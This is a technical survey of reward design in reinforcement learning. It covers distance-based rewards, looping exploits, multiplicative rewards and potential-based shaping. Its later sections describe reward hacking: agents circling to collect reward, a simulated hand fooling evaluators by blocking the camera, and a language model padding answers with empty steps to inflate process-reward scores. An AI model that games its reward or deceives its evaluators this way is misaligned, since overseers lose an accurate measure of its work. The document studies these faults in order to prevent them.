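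A safer way to discourage reversing is to keep v cos θ and subtract a penalty for driving backwards, much as Lee and colleagues did with their search-and-rescue robot. Progress still cancels around any closed loop, so the penalty can only lower the total reward for a loop. A small penalty is enough. If turning round takes two seconds and the penalty is a tenth of the reversing speed, turning is better on any drive longer than 20 seconds. Giving zero reward in reverse would bring back the loophole in one-sided progress.

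A reward for speed in whatever direction the robot faces, with no term for which way it should go, doesn't discourage circling. The *Design Notes* for osrbot, a small walking-robot project, report that the robot could rotate while its forward speed looked good, so the project added a penalty for turning and increased the existing penalty for sideways motion.

### Unity's Walker

The reward for Walker, a simulated humanoid in Unity's machine-learning toolkit, also changed from a sum to a product. The older code, in Unity's *Fix Walker bug with dirToTarget (#3309)*, adds 0.03 times the speed of the hips towards the target, 0.01 times the hips' alignment with the target, and terms for the head. A later documentation change replaces the sum with a product of two factors between 0 and 1. One measures how well the body's velocity matches a goal velocity, and the other measures how well the head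 points in the goal direction. Unity gives the same reason as for Crawler.

The benchmark score for walking in a fixed direction rose from 1,500 to 3,500 with the change. This doesn't show that the product works better, because the scale of the reward also changed, and the task changed from moving as fast as possible to matching a set speed.

The code by HH, in *custom setter for TargetWalkingSpeed*, contains the formula for the velocity factor. If V is the goal speed and Δ is the size of the difference between the actual and goal velocities, counted as V if it is larger, the factor is

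(1 − (Δ/V)²)².

The factor equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for standing still, moving sideways or retreating. Retreating therefore isn't penalized, as when closing speed is cut off at zero, and some loops earn reward. At the goal speed, the factor is positive only while the walker moves within 60 degrees of the goal direction. Walking in a steady circle earns at most 17% as much as walking straight, a much smaller share than under the Jetbot's exponential.

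The formula also slightly favours slow walking over a fixed distance. The gain is largest at two thirds of the goal speed, where the factor is 0.79 and the trip takes 50% more steps, so the undiscounted total is 19% higher than at the goal speed.

### Early rewards on the way across a city

In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, the agent does have a place to reach. It moves through a network of street-level photographs about 10 metres apart, and each goal is a circle with a radius of 100 metres. As already described, it also receives a proximity reward near the goal, once per photograph and only when its distance is falling. The early reward at distance d is

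max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × (reward for reaching the goal).

This reward is closeness multiplied by a progress factor of either 1 or 0. On a direct approach, the agent passes photographs at about 190 metres, 180 metres and so on down to 110 metres from the goal. It earns early rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 of the goal reward, which add up to 4.5 times the goal reward.

Without the once-per-photograph rule, the agent could step back and forth between 120 and 110 metres and collect 0.9 of a goal reward every second step. With the rule, the early rewards eventually run out. But retreating still has no penalty, so a detour could increase the total reward where parallel streets lead to the goal. The agent could walk back out along one street, return along another with photographs it hasn't visited, and collect up to another 4.5 goal rewards.

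This detour leaves the agent less time to reach other goals, because it gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the current one and has only 1,000 steps per episode. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* reports that the number of steps to a goal grows linearly with the straight-line distance, which suggests that the agent doesn't wander much on the way. The agent could still make a detour near the goal, because that would add about the same number of steps to every trip and the growth would still be linear.

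The designers had another reason to keep the early rewards close to the goal, which was to make the agent learn to use the goal's description. The agent receives its previous reward as an input, along with the photograph and the description. If early rewards covered a large area, it could find the goal by following rising rewards and never learn to use the description. Larger reward zones sped up training, but the designers preferred to start with goals within 500 metres and gradually move them further away. Rewards scattered at random to encourage exploration were ineffective by themselves.

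### Does a product train better agents than a sum?

The most detailed comparison is in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, in which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to control a racing drone's four motors so that the drone rotated as the pilot commanded. An earlier system, Neuroflight, had summed five reward terms with weights from 1 to a billion, and only one of dozens of its agents could be controlled on the real drone.

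Mysore and colleagues replaced the five terms with three scores between 0 and 1, for following the commanded rotation, changing the motor outputs smoothly, and keeping the motors near the 34% thrust needed to hover. They multiplied the scores and took the cube root, which gives the geometric mean. Like Unity, they wanted to stop the agent from neglecting one objective in favour of another.

Every agent trained this way could fly the real drone. In flight tests, the drone drew 5.9 amperes on average, compared with 22.9 under the best Neuroflight agent. But Mysore and colleagues had also changed what the agent observed and which commands it practised on, so these results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the reward terms.

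They therefore ran a separate comparison on four standard simulated tasks with three learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and SAC. Half Cheetah and Ant are running creatures whose reward includes forward progress. Acrobot and Pendulum have to swing up and balance. Each cell below gives the average score of agents trained on the sum, followed by the average score of agents trained on the product. Both are scored by the sum.

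| Task | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 2,273 / 1,659 | 1,875 / 1,435 | 949 / 1,260 |
| Ant | 1,687 / 1,543 | 362 / 198 | 1,300 / −138 |
| Acrobot | 463 / 649 | 462 / 514 | 513 / 736 |
| Pendulum | 298 / 349 | 287 / 312 | 416 / 405 |

The product-trained agents won six of these twelve comparisons, even though the other agents had trained on the score used to judge them. They won five of six on the balancing tasks but only one of six on the running tasks. Mysore and colleagues found that the Half Cheetah agents trained on the sum with DDPG and PPO ran further by using more energy and pushing their joints to the limit more often. When scored by the product, the product-trained agents won nine of twelve.

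The main claim is that products make training more consistent. Scores varied less between product-trained agents in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and in 13 of these the variation fell by more than half. But consistency isn't always a good sign: the SAC agents on Ant had some of the most consistent scores because they all failed in the same way. They also failed when trained on the scaled progress score alone, so multiplication was probably not the main cause of the failure.

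Acrobot is the fairest of the four tests because it is the only one where the sum and the product used the same scores. In the other three, the standard sum had its own hand-tuned weights, so the comparison mixes the effect of multiplying with the effect of rescaling. On Acrobot, agents trained on the sum got stuck in local optima, and those trained on the product did better on both measures with every algorithm.

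*Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, supports the result on the drone. The group multiplied the agent's estimated return by scores for smooth control, instead of multiplying the rewards at each step. They trained six agents with the product and six with a weighted sum. Even after an extensive search for good weights, results varied much more with the sum than with the product, and the product performed better with less tuning.

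Tassa and colleagues kept the reward terms in the Control Suite between 0 and 1, and noted that designers could then average or multiply them without leaving that range. According to a rough summary in *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward for the suite's walking task is a height score times a speed score. Two years after Tassa and colleagues, Mysore and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to propose multiplying rewards as a deliberate design choice for better learning. That claim is too broad. Their more distinctive contribution was to argue for products in general and test them against sums.

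Their formula would need changes before it could reward an agent for reaching a target. Its scores range from 0 to 1, so a progress score can't penalise retreat. With two scores, closeness and progress, the reward is the square root of their product, which favours slow travel. A vehicle moving at a quarter of its speed earns half as much per step but takes four times as many steps, so it earns twice as much for the same trip.

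They also add a small number ε to each score, so that a single zero doesn't hide differences in the others. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards language models for their reasoning, likewise keeps its penalty factors above zero. In a distance reward, ε would give an orbiting vehicle some reward again. If ε were 0.01, an orbit one metre from the target would earn the square root of 0.51 × 0.01, or about 0.07 per step. With γ = 0.99, orbiting indefinitely would earn a discounted total of about 7.

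*CaRL* (2025), which trains a simulated car, avoids the problem with the root by leaving progress unchanged. At each step, it multiplies the percentage of the route just completed by a set of penalty factors. A car that drives half as fast earns half as much per step for twice as many steps, so it gains nothing by going slowly. Running a red light or hitting something ends the episode and also subtracts 1.0 from the reward. Leaving the road ends the episode with no extra penalty, but the car still loses the reward for the rest of the route.

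### A lunar robot that has to reach and hold a pose

Some products contain no progress term at all. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The robot has to bring its gripper to a given position and orientation up to 2.5 metres away, over rough ground in lunar gravity. Its main reward is

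(position score × orientation score) × base score.

The first two scores rise towards 1 as the gripper's errors shrink. The base score rises as the body approaches the target and stays at 1 within a set distance, so the robot has no reason to walk right on top of the target, where its arm would be too cramped to use.

This product is a proximity reward, since a robot collects it at every step even when it isn't moving. But the robot has no reason to hover short of the target, because arriving doesn't end the episode and holding the exact pose earns the most. Because the position and orientation terms are multiplied, a robot with its gripper in the right place but pointing the wrong way earns little, so it has to correct both errors.

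The base score is meant to get the robot walking when the target is out of reach. Because it is multiplied by the other scores, it has little effect when they are close to zero, so they have to fall off slowly at long range. Close to the target they have to fall off quickly, or an error of 10 centimetres would earn almost the same reward as an error of 2. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore use a score of the form e^(−error/width), with a width that shrinks in steps as the error falls.

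Whenever the width shrinks, the score drops, even though the robot has just moved closer. If the width halves from 1 metre to 0.5 metres when the error falls below 0.5 metres, the score drops from 0.61 to 0.37 and doesn't recover until the error reaches 0.25 metres. A robot that hasn't yet learned to get that close earns more by stopping just outside the boundary. The trained robot evidently got past any such boundaries, since its average position error was 3.2 centimetres. Changing the width smoothly could avoid the drop, if the error shrank faster than the width.

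Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also require every reward term to be zero or positive, because their safety method multiplies the whole reward by another factor. If the robot breaks a limit, such as joint speed, the method treats the episode as ending with some probability, up to 25% for the less serious limits, and reduces the reward by that proportion.

When the total reward is negative, the robot gains by breaking the limit. Suppose it receives 0.2 for the task and a penalty of 1 for using too much power, which total −0.8. If it also breaks a limit, the total is multiplied by 0.75 and rises to −0.6. This sign trap matters most early in training, when the robot receives little reward for the task and penalties can easily outweigh that reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore reward low power use and smooth movement instead of penalising their opposites, so breaking a limit can never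 raise the total.

These extra rewards are added to the main product, so a robot that stands still far from the target can collect nearly all of the rewards for low power and smooth movement. It can also collect them at the target, so they don't give it a reason to stay away.

The planned experiments measure accuracy, the effects of terrain and soil, and the effect of removing safety constraints. They don't compare the product with a sum, so the robot's accuracy is not evidence that multiplying was the better choice.

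### When circling is the task

In Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* tasks, the agent is supposed to go round and round a ring. Its reward at each step is

1/(1 + distance from the ring) × sideways speed,

where sideways speed is the part of the agent's velocity at right angles to the line from the centre, counted as positive when it travels anticlockwise.

An agent on the ring earns 1 per second by travelling anticlockwise at one metre per second and loses 1 per second by going clockwise at that speed. It earns nothing by standing still or driving straight across the ring. One metre off the ring, travelling anticlockwise at the same speed earns 0.5 per second. A centred orbit earned nothing when the second factor was closing speed, but it earns the most reward when that factor is sideways speed.

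Each lap of the ring gives the agent a reward equal to the lap's length in metres, and the agent can keep circling until the episode ends after 500 steps. This reward can't be a potential difference, because potential differences sum to zero over a full lap.

Swinging back and forth along the ring earns nothing, because the clockwise half cancels the anticlockwise half. An agent could travel anticlockwise on the ring and return clockwise one metre away from it, where the penalty is only half as large. That would earn about a quarter as much per metre as driving laps, so the intended behaviour still earns the most reward.

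## Other repairs, and a comparison on the same paths

### An arrival bonus that beats every loop

The simplest repair keeps the distance reward and adds an arrival bonus large enough that reaching the target earns more than the best loop. For the vehicle on the plane, the bonus had to be about 67 under the proximity reward and 49 under one-sided progress.

The required bonus depends on γ as well as on the reward. If the designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent looks further ahead, the bonus for the proximity reward has to rise from 67 to 667. Loops far from the target, like the racing boat's lagoon, also require a larger bonus, because the agent discounts it over the whole trip. With γ at 0.99, if a loop earns 0.3 per step, a bonus of 30 is enough beside the target, but from 200 steps away it has to be about 220.

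Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, give a mobile robot a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and scale each per-step term to lie between −1 and 1. One term rewards small accelerations and another rewards driving at a set speed, so a robot circling steadily at that speed gets the maximum for both. With each term at full weight and γ = 0.99, circling forever would earn a discounted total of 200 from these two terms, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

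### A cost for every step

Subtracting a fixed penalty at every step gives a loop a negative total reward if the penalty is higher than the loop's average reward per step. Under one-sided progress, driving back and forth earns half a point per step, so a penalty of 0.6 is enough. A direct approach at one metre per step still earns 0.4 per step. But a vehicle that manages only half a metre per step loses 0.1 per step even on a perfect approach, so crashing early can again score better than continuing.

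The purest version drops distance altogether and gives −1 per step until arrival. This slowed learning on the simulated arm that Vasan and colleagues used, but the agents ended up better than those trained on negative distance plus a bonus. They reached a large target in 18.5 steps on average, against 56.9 for the others, and a small target in 43.0, against 70.2. They also stayed inside the target longer, and with the small target they scored higher even on the distance-based reward.

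A loophole can't explain the slower arms, because arriving quickly was the best policy under both rewards. Part of the difference may come from when episodes ended. With −1 per step, an episode ended once the arm came to rest in the target. With the distance-based reward, it always lasted 1,000 steps, and a competent arm spends most of them sitting on the target. Arms trained with −1 per step therefore made far more approaches in the same number of steps.

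On two real robot arms, the speed advantage was marginal. The comparison reward there was between 0 and 4 per step and rose as the target filled more of the area near the centre of the camera image, so it effectively rewarded proximity.

Vasan and colleagues also prevented the agent from avoiding the time penalty by timing out. After a time-out, the arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays the same, and the agent receives a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

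### When moving costs more than waiting

A penalty per step can also teach an agent to stand still if moving adds to the penalty. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to walk to their goals with as little energy as possible. In their model, the energy used per second, per kilogram of body weight, is 2.23 for being alive plus 1.26v² for walking at speed v. Covering a given distance takes the least energy at 1.33 metres per second, where walking uses twice as much energy per second as standing.

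Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a higher return than standing still, because the penalties stop on arrival. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the agent's effective horizon is only about ten seconds. If we ignore the time limit, standing still forever then has a smaller total discounted penalty than walking at any speed to a goal more than about 11 metres away. The trained agents did stand still. In a task where 40 agents had to cross a circle, their energy score was 460 (lower is better), compared with 67 when the reward also included a term for closing speed.

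Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose the weight of that term so that γ no longer affects the best speed. They derive it with calculus, but there is a shorter way to see why it works. If a and b are the two energy constants, the reward per second for walking straight at the goal becomes

−a − bv² + 2√(ab)·v = −(√a − √b·v)².

This reward is zero at the ideal speed and negative at every other speed. An agent that walks at the ideal speed earns zero at every step, so its total is zero with or without discounting.

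Another reward in the comparison combined closing speed with a penalty for deviating from the preferred speed, whatever the direction of travel. An agent that should wait its turn is therefore penalised for standing still but not for wandering about at that speed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the resulting detours "bicycle-like". When 20 agents had to pass through a narrow gap, this reward's energy score was more than twice as bad as that of any other reward that guided agents towards the goal.

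They also tried penalizing agents that hadn't arrived by the end of the episode. The penalty equaled the energy an ideal walker would need to cover the remaining distance. Without the closing-speed term, agents exploited this by approaching slowly, because the penalty was smaller than the energy they would have used to walk the rest of the way. Basing the estimate on the agent's own average speed worked better.

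Freitag and colleagues address the problem of agents standing still by training in two stages. The agent first learns from the task reward alone, and they add penalties for large or jerky actions only once it has learned the task reasonably well. Agents trained on the full reward from the start often satisfied the penalties and ignored the task. Two-stage training helped most when the penalties were heavily weighted.

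### Paying only for a new closest distance

*GLST* rewards the agent only for getting closer to the target than it has been so far in the episode. If m is the smallest distance so far, the reward is max(0, m − d′). Detours are not penalized, and a loop earns nothing after its first lap, so even a small arrival bonus is enough to make reaching the target better than circling it.

However, the agent has to know its record. A vehicle that drives from 5 metres to 4 earns 1 if 5 metres was its record, but 0 if it has already been at 3 metres. The six numbers that describe its state are the same in both cases. A learner given only those numbers will average the two rewards, so it may go back for rewards it has already collected.

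Adding m to the state as a seventh number solves this. The fall in m at each step is then signed progress, measured on the record instead of the distance. If the designer uses −m as the potential and rewards each step with m − γm′, where m′ is the record after the step, the theorem about potential-based shaping applies exactly.

The weakness is a lack of guidance after a wrong turn. If a vehicle comes within a metre of the target on the wrong side of a wall, it gets no reward for going round the wall until it is within a metre of the target on the other side. The vehicle is not penalised for the detour, but its reward is sparse along the way.

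### Pairs of attempts that push each other apart

A wall can trap an agent even when no loop earns it extra reward. Alexander Trott and colleagues designed a repair for this problem in *Keeping Your Distance*. Most of their experiments reward only the agent's final position, so circling accumulates no reward. In their first example, the agent takes five steps along a bent circular track, and its reward is minus its final straight-line distance to the goal. The agent settles where the track passes close to the goal without leading directly to it.

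If the designer knows where the trap is, a bonus for ending far from it is enough. Trott and colleagues estimate the trap from the agent's own behaviour. The agent makes two attempts from the same start to the same goal, and each attempt treats the other's final position as a place to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's end).

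If the two attempts end 3 and 4 metres from the goal and 2 metres apart, they earn −1 and −2. If both end at the same spot 3 metres from the goal, they earn −3 each, so gathering at one spot is worse than spreading out. The learner also ignores the closer attempt unless it reached the goal or ended near the other one. Once one attempt reaches the goal, the two distances in the formula are equal for the other attempt, so it earns 0 if it fails, and the reward is the plain sparse reward.

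In a maze, all five agents trained with paired attempts found the goal, while agents trained on the plain distance never did. Another method, which learns from failed attempts by treating their end points as the goals, succeeded in one run out of five. Training on the plain distance also failed in a Minecraft building task. Early in training, most blocks the agent placed were wrong and increased the distance to the target structure, so within about 1,000 episodes it stopped placing blocks. With paired attempts, it learned to build accurately.

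The method needs control over where episodes start, and a threshold for how close the two ends must be before the learner uses both. Success depended strongly on that threshold in long U-shaped corridors, where almost every position on the correct route is further from the goal than the trap is.

### Checking the distance reward against the task reward

In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal present HEPO, a method that keeps the designer's imperfect shaping reward but controls its effect. HEPO trains two agents that share their experience. The reference agent learns from the shaping reward alone. The main agent learns from both the shaping reward and the task reward, and it must do at least as well on the task as the reference agent. HEPO increases the weight of the task reward when the main agent does worse than the reference agent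 and decreases it when the main agent does better.

On 29 simulated robot tasks, the main agent beat one trained on shaping alone 62% of the time. Lee, Hong and Agrawal also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO outperformed ordinary training on nine of the twelve rewards. Two of the other three had the wrong sign on the distance, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and every method scored zero with them.

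Those two cases suggest that HEPO can't repair a shaping reward whose best policy is to circle. If the reward makes the reference agent circle, that agent never arrives and its task score is zero. A main agent that also circles gets the same score, so it satisfies the constraint and the weight of the task reward doesn't rise. HEPO can help when the reference agent arrives at least sometimes.

In the same comparison, potential-based shaping scored only 2% of what the benchmark's own shaping reward achieved. The potential was the benchmark's per-step shaping reward, which nobody had designed to estimate how good a state is, so the result is little evidence of how well potentials designed for that purpose would work.

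### A potential that is never too low

*Quasipseudometric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2025) proposes a condition under which shaping should not slow learning. The task reward is −1 per step until arrival, and the potential of each state must be at least as high as the best return the agent can get from there. This means the potential must never overestimate how long the trip will take.

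Straight-line distance is a natural starting point because no route is shorter, but it has to be converted into a discounted number of steps. From 20 metres away, the vehicle's best return is about −18, so a potential of −d, or −20, is slightly too low.

Valieva and Banerjee prove that, under this condition, the best achievable returns keep a property built into certain neural networks for goal-reaching tasks, namely that going via an intermediate point never beats going directly. They conjecture that shaping can then only help. Wiewiora's result suggests a reason to believe this. If Q-values start at zero, a potential that is never too low makes the agent begin with optimistic estimates, so it keeps trying actions until their results fall short of those estimates. But the condition doesn't ensure that shaping helps, since a potential of zero everywhere satisfies it and does nothing.

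Valieva and Banerjee tested the idea on 12 tasks with simulated robot arms and hands. Their recommended potential sped up learning in four tasks and significantly slowed it in none. Using the plain negative distance as the potential slowed learning in six, and the benchmark's default distance rewards, which are not potential-based, did worse in all 12. With a second network design, the recommended potential hurt in one task, which they attribute to a setting they hadn't tuned for it.

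How often a reward breaks the condition is only loosely related to how slowly the agent learns. In the simplest reaching task, the plain distance broke the condition in about 91% of cases but did not significantly harm learning. In one of the egg-turning tasks, it broke the condition in only 44% of cases but did harm learning.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward code. In the best-known method, Eureka, the model writes several rewards, software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code based on the training statistics. In October 2026, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* ran a small version of this loop with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidate rewards each.

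In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a loop exploit in a reward written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The reward included 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

An automatic check caught it. When the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the check warns the model, which then rewrites the code. At 0.02 per step, the reward reaches 0.5 in 25 steps. On this task, success averaged 58% with rewards written in one attempt and 98% after revision.

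The check also raises false alarms, because an agent that is learning well can collect intermediate rewards before it first succeeds. On another task, removing the check raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs. Much of the benefit of revision seems to come from giving the model a general list of common mistakes. When first attempts and revisions both had such a list, none of six comparisons across three language models showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

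This kind of check needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance by itself. If the designer had supplied the CoastRunners score as the measure of success, the circling boat would have passed the check.

Measuring only success can also miss a fault. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that pushes a package to a target with both hands. When GPT-5 received only numerical feedback, it wrote rewards that led the robot to throw the package. When a model also reviewed videos of the robot, it detected in one round that the robot was pushing with its torso, and it multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by a measure of contact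 with both hands. Over several rounds, the score that another language model gave for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

This product blocks the shortcut the reviewer saw. But the code also sets negative values of the term to zero, so the term doesn't penalize the robot when the package moves back. In principle, the robot could collect reward repeatedly by pushing the package forward and bringing it back, though there is no report that it did.

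Language models could also write closest-distance rewards. Wang and colleagues let the reward code store data between steps, so it could keep track of the closest distance so far. But their agent observes only the squares around it, so its observations wouldn't include that distance. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* fixes the observations and the rules for ending an episode before the search starts, so the language model couldn't add the closest distance to the observations there either.

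### Eight rewards on five paths

The table gives the discounted return of eight rewards on five paths, all starting 3 metres from the target, with γ = 0.99 and no arrival bonus. On the straight path, the vehicle reaches the target in three steps. It follows the other paths forever. The centred circle has a radius of 3 metres, and the off-centre circle has a radius of 2 metres and a centre 5 metres from the target. In the swing, the vehicle moves to 2 metres from the target in two half-metre steps and returns in one step. The products use closeness g = 1/(1 + d) and leave out the errors from moving in steps.

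If another path earns more than the straight one, the reward needs a bonus at least as large as the difference. Loops closer to the target can need a larger bonus. Potential-based shaping gives every path the same return, so the task reward determines which path is best. The circle centred on the target earns the same as standing still in every row, because none of these formulas distinguishes moving at a constant distance from not moving.

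| Reward | Straight to the target | Centred circle | Off-centre circle | Swing in and out | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity reward, 1/(1 + d′) | 1.8 | 25 | 17 | 29 | 25 |
| Negative distance, −d′ | −3.0 | −300 | −521 | −250 | −300 |
| Signed progress, d − d′ | 3.0 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One-sided progress, max(0, d − d′) | 3.0 | 0 | 30 | 34 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping, d − γd′ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
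| g × signed closing speed | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g × closing speed cut off at zero | 1.4 | 0 | 5.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| g × cosine of direction | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 9.8 | 0 |

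## Why the fault recurs wherever partial progress is rewarded

The vehicle's problem can also occur with rewards that aren't based on distance. It can arise whenever an agent is rewarded for partial progress, can collect that reward repeatedly, and stops receiving it when the task is finished.

Suppose a cycle takes k steps and earns a discounted total of c, after subtracting any penalties along the way. Repeating it forever earns c/(1 − γᵏ). If finishing the task earns a one-time reward B, cycling is better than finishing at once whenever

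c > (1 − γᵏ)B.

When γ is close to 1, cycling beats finishing if it earns the agent more than about (1 − γ)B per step, the same threshold as for the vehicle parked beside its target. With no discounting and a time limit, any positive amount is enough, and the best policy is to cycle until there is just enough time left to finish.

Such a cycle was available to both the bicycle and the racing boat. Until the agent finds the cycle, a faulty reward can look sound, as it did for a long time with the image-navigation agents in *OVRL-V2*.

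### Faults that no shaping rule can fix

Krakovna and colleagues treat badly designed shaping as only one cause of specification gaming. The designer can also define the finished task incorrectly, as with the robot arm that flipped the block.

People who judge an agent's behaviour can make mistakes too. In one example, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Bugs in a simulator are another cause. A robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

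Finally, an agent in the real world may be able to influence the reward itself. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is meant to satisfy its users and does so by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In all these cases the fault comes from something other than the shaping, so potential-based shaping would not fix it.

These causes aren't always clearly distinct. Krakovna and colleagues call the racing boat's points a shaping reward, but the boat received no other reward, so we could equally say its designers described the task wrongly.

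An agent can also go wrong when its reward has no flaws. *Reward Function Design*, a blog post about AI alignment, distinguishes specification gaming from "goal misgeneralization". In goal misgeneralization, the agent chooses plans using its own learned estimates of their value, and those estimates can be wrong in situations unlike its training.

### Why a reward that never misleads is so hard to find

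*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an agent can choose among all policies, it is almost impossible to find a simple reward under which a better score never means worse behaviour.

The *proxy* is the reward used in training, and the *true reward* is the one that captures what the designer wants. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if one policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is *unhackable*. Two policies that tie under either reward don't make the pair hackable.

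In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can pick any set of rooms, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no set scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

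Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse robot the higher score.

The general proof uses the same trick. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Suppose the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore matches one of these mixtures in true return and one, possibly different, in proxy return. If the two mixtures differ, any mixture between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which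 would make the pair hackable. So for every policy the two mixtures must be the same, and the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same return.

This proof requires an agent that can flip a coin at the start and remember the outcome. Skalse and colleagues extend it to memoryless agents that choose their actions at random at each step. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

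Skalse and colleagues presented a theorem that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, by creating or breaking ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, because it fails for some very small sets. For instance, if a set contains only two policies and their true values differ, a proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them correctly or reverses them.

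Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Plain signed progress fails it, as the two routes around the building showed, but it still doesn't reward circling.

Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and true rewards, however small, including those that training would never reveal. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy return and a high true return, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, so it doesn't strictly cover a vehicle on a continuous plane.

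Given the theorem, a designer can't expect to show that a distance reward outside the potential-based form is safe for every policy the agent might learn, and so still has to check the individual loops. Skalse and colleagues also recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a trained policy before using it.

### Language models rewarded for each step

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem in written steps. Rewarding it only for a correct final answer gives a sparse reward. Designers can also score each step with a *process reward model*, a second network trained to estimate whether the solution is correct so far.

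The model can keep earning reward by writing more steps that score well, much as an agent can by circling its target. It can't return to an earlier state, though, because its text only grows longer.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same fault in a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. The model's solutions filled up with short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually with single words and emoji. In one example, vague steps such as "Establish formula" scored above 0.9, and the whole response earned 146.42. A correct answer was worth only 5 under the weights listed for the experiments.

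The process reward model gave the emptiest steps low scores, such as 0.13 for "Step nothing". But all the scores were positive, so even a bad step increased the total, just as a vehicle under a proximity reward earns something wherever it waits.

In principle, a model would earn the most reward by padding for as long as possible and then giving the right answer. Accuracy fell anyway, probably because the reward for padding was so much larger than the reward for being right.

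*Clip*, one of two repairs that Gao and colleagues tested, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Steps that score above the threshold then earn nothing and steps below it lose reward, so padding can't raise the total.

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no reward. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. The rewards always add up to the first step's score, here 0.9, so the total can't exceed the maximum score of 1.

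The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems the model solved, first when it always chose the most likely next word and then when it sampled words at random.

| Reward | Likeliest word | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Plus step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
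| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but adding the repaired step scores improved results only slightly over rewarding correct answers alone. The improvement was also small for most of the other models that Gao and colleagues tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping, which rewards a step for the rise in score since the previous step, but Delta subtracts in the opposite direction. The learner credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, and under Delta those rewards add up to the step's own score. So if the answer will be right either way, writing one more high-scoring step still earns up to 1 more than finishing. Applying Clip first removes this advantage, because no step can then score above zero. This may be why the combination did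 best in the first column, though the differences are too small to be sure.

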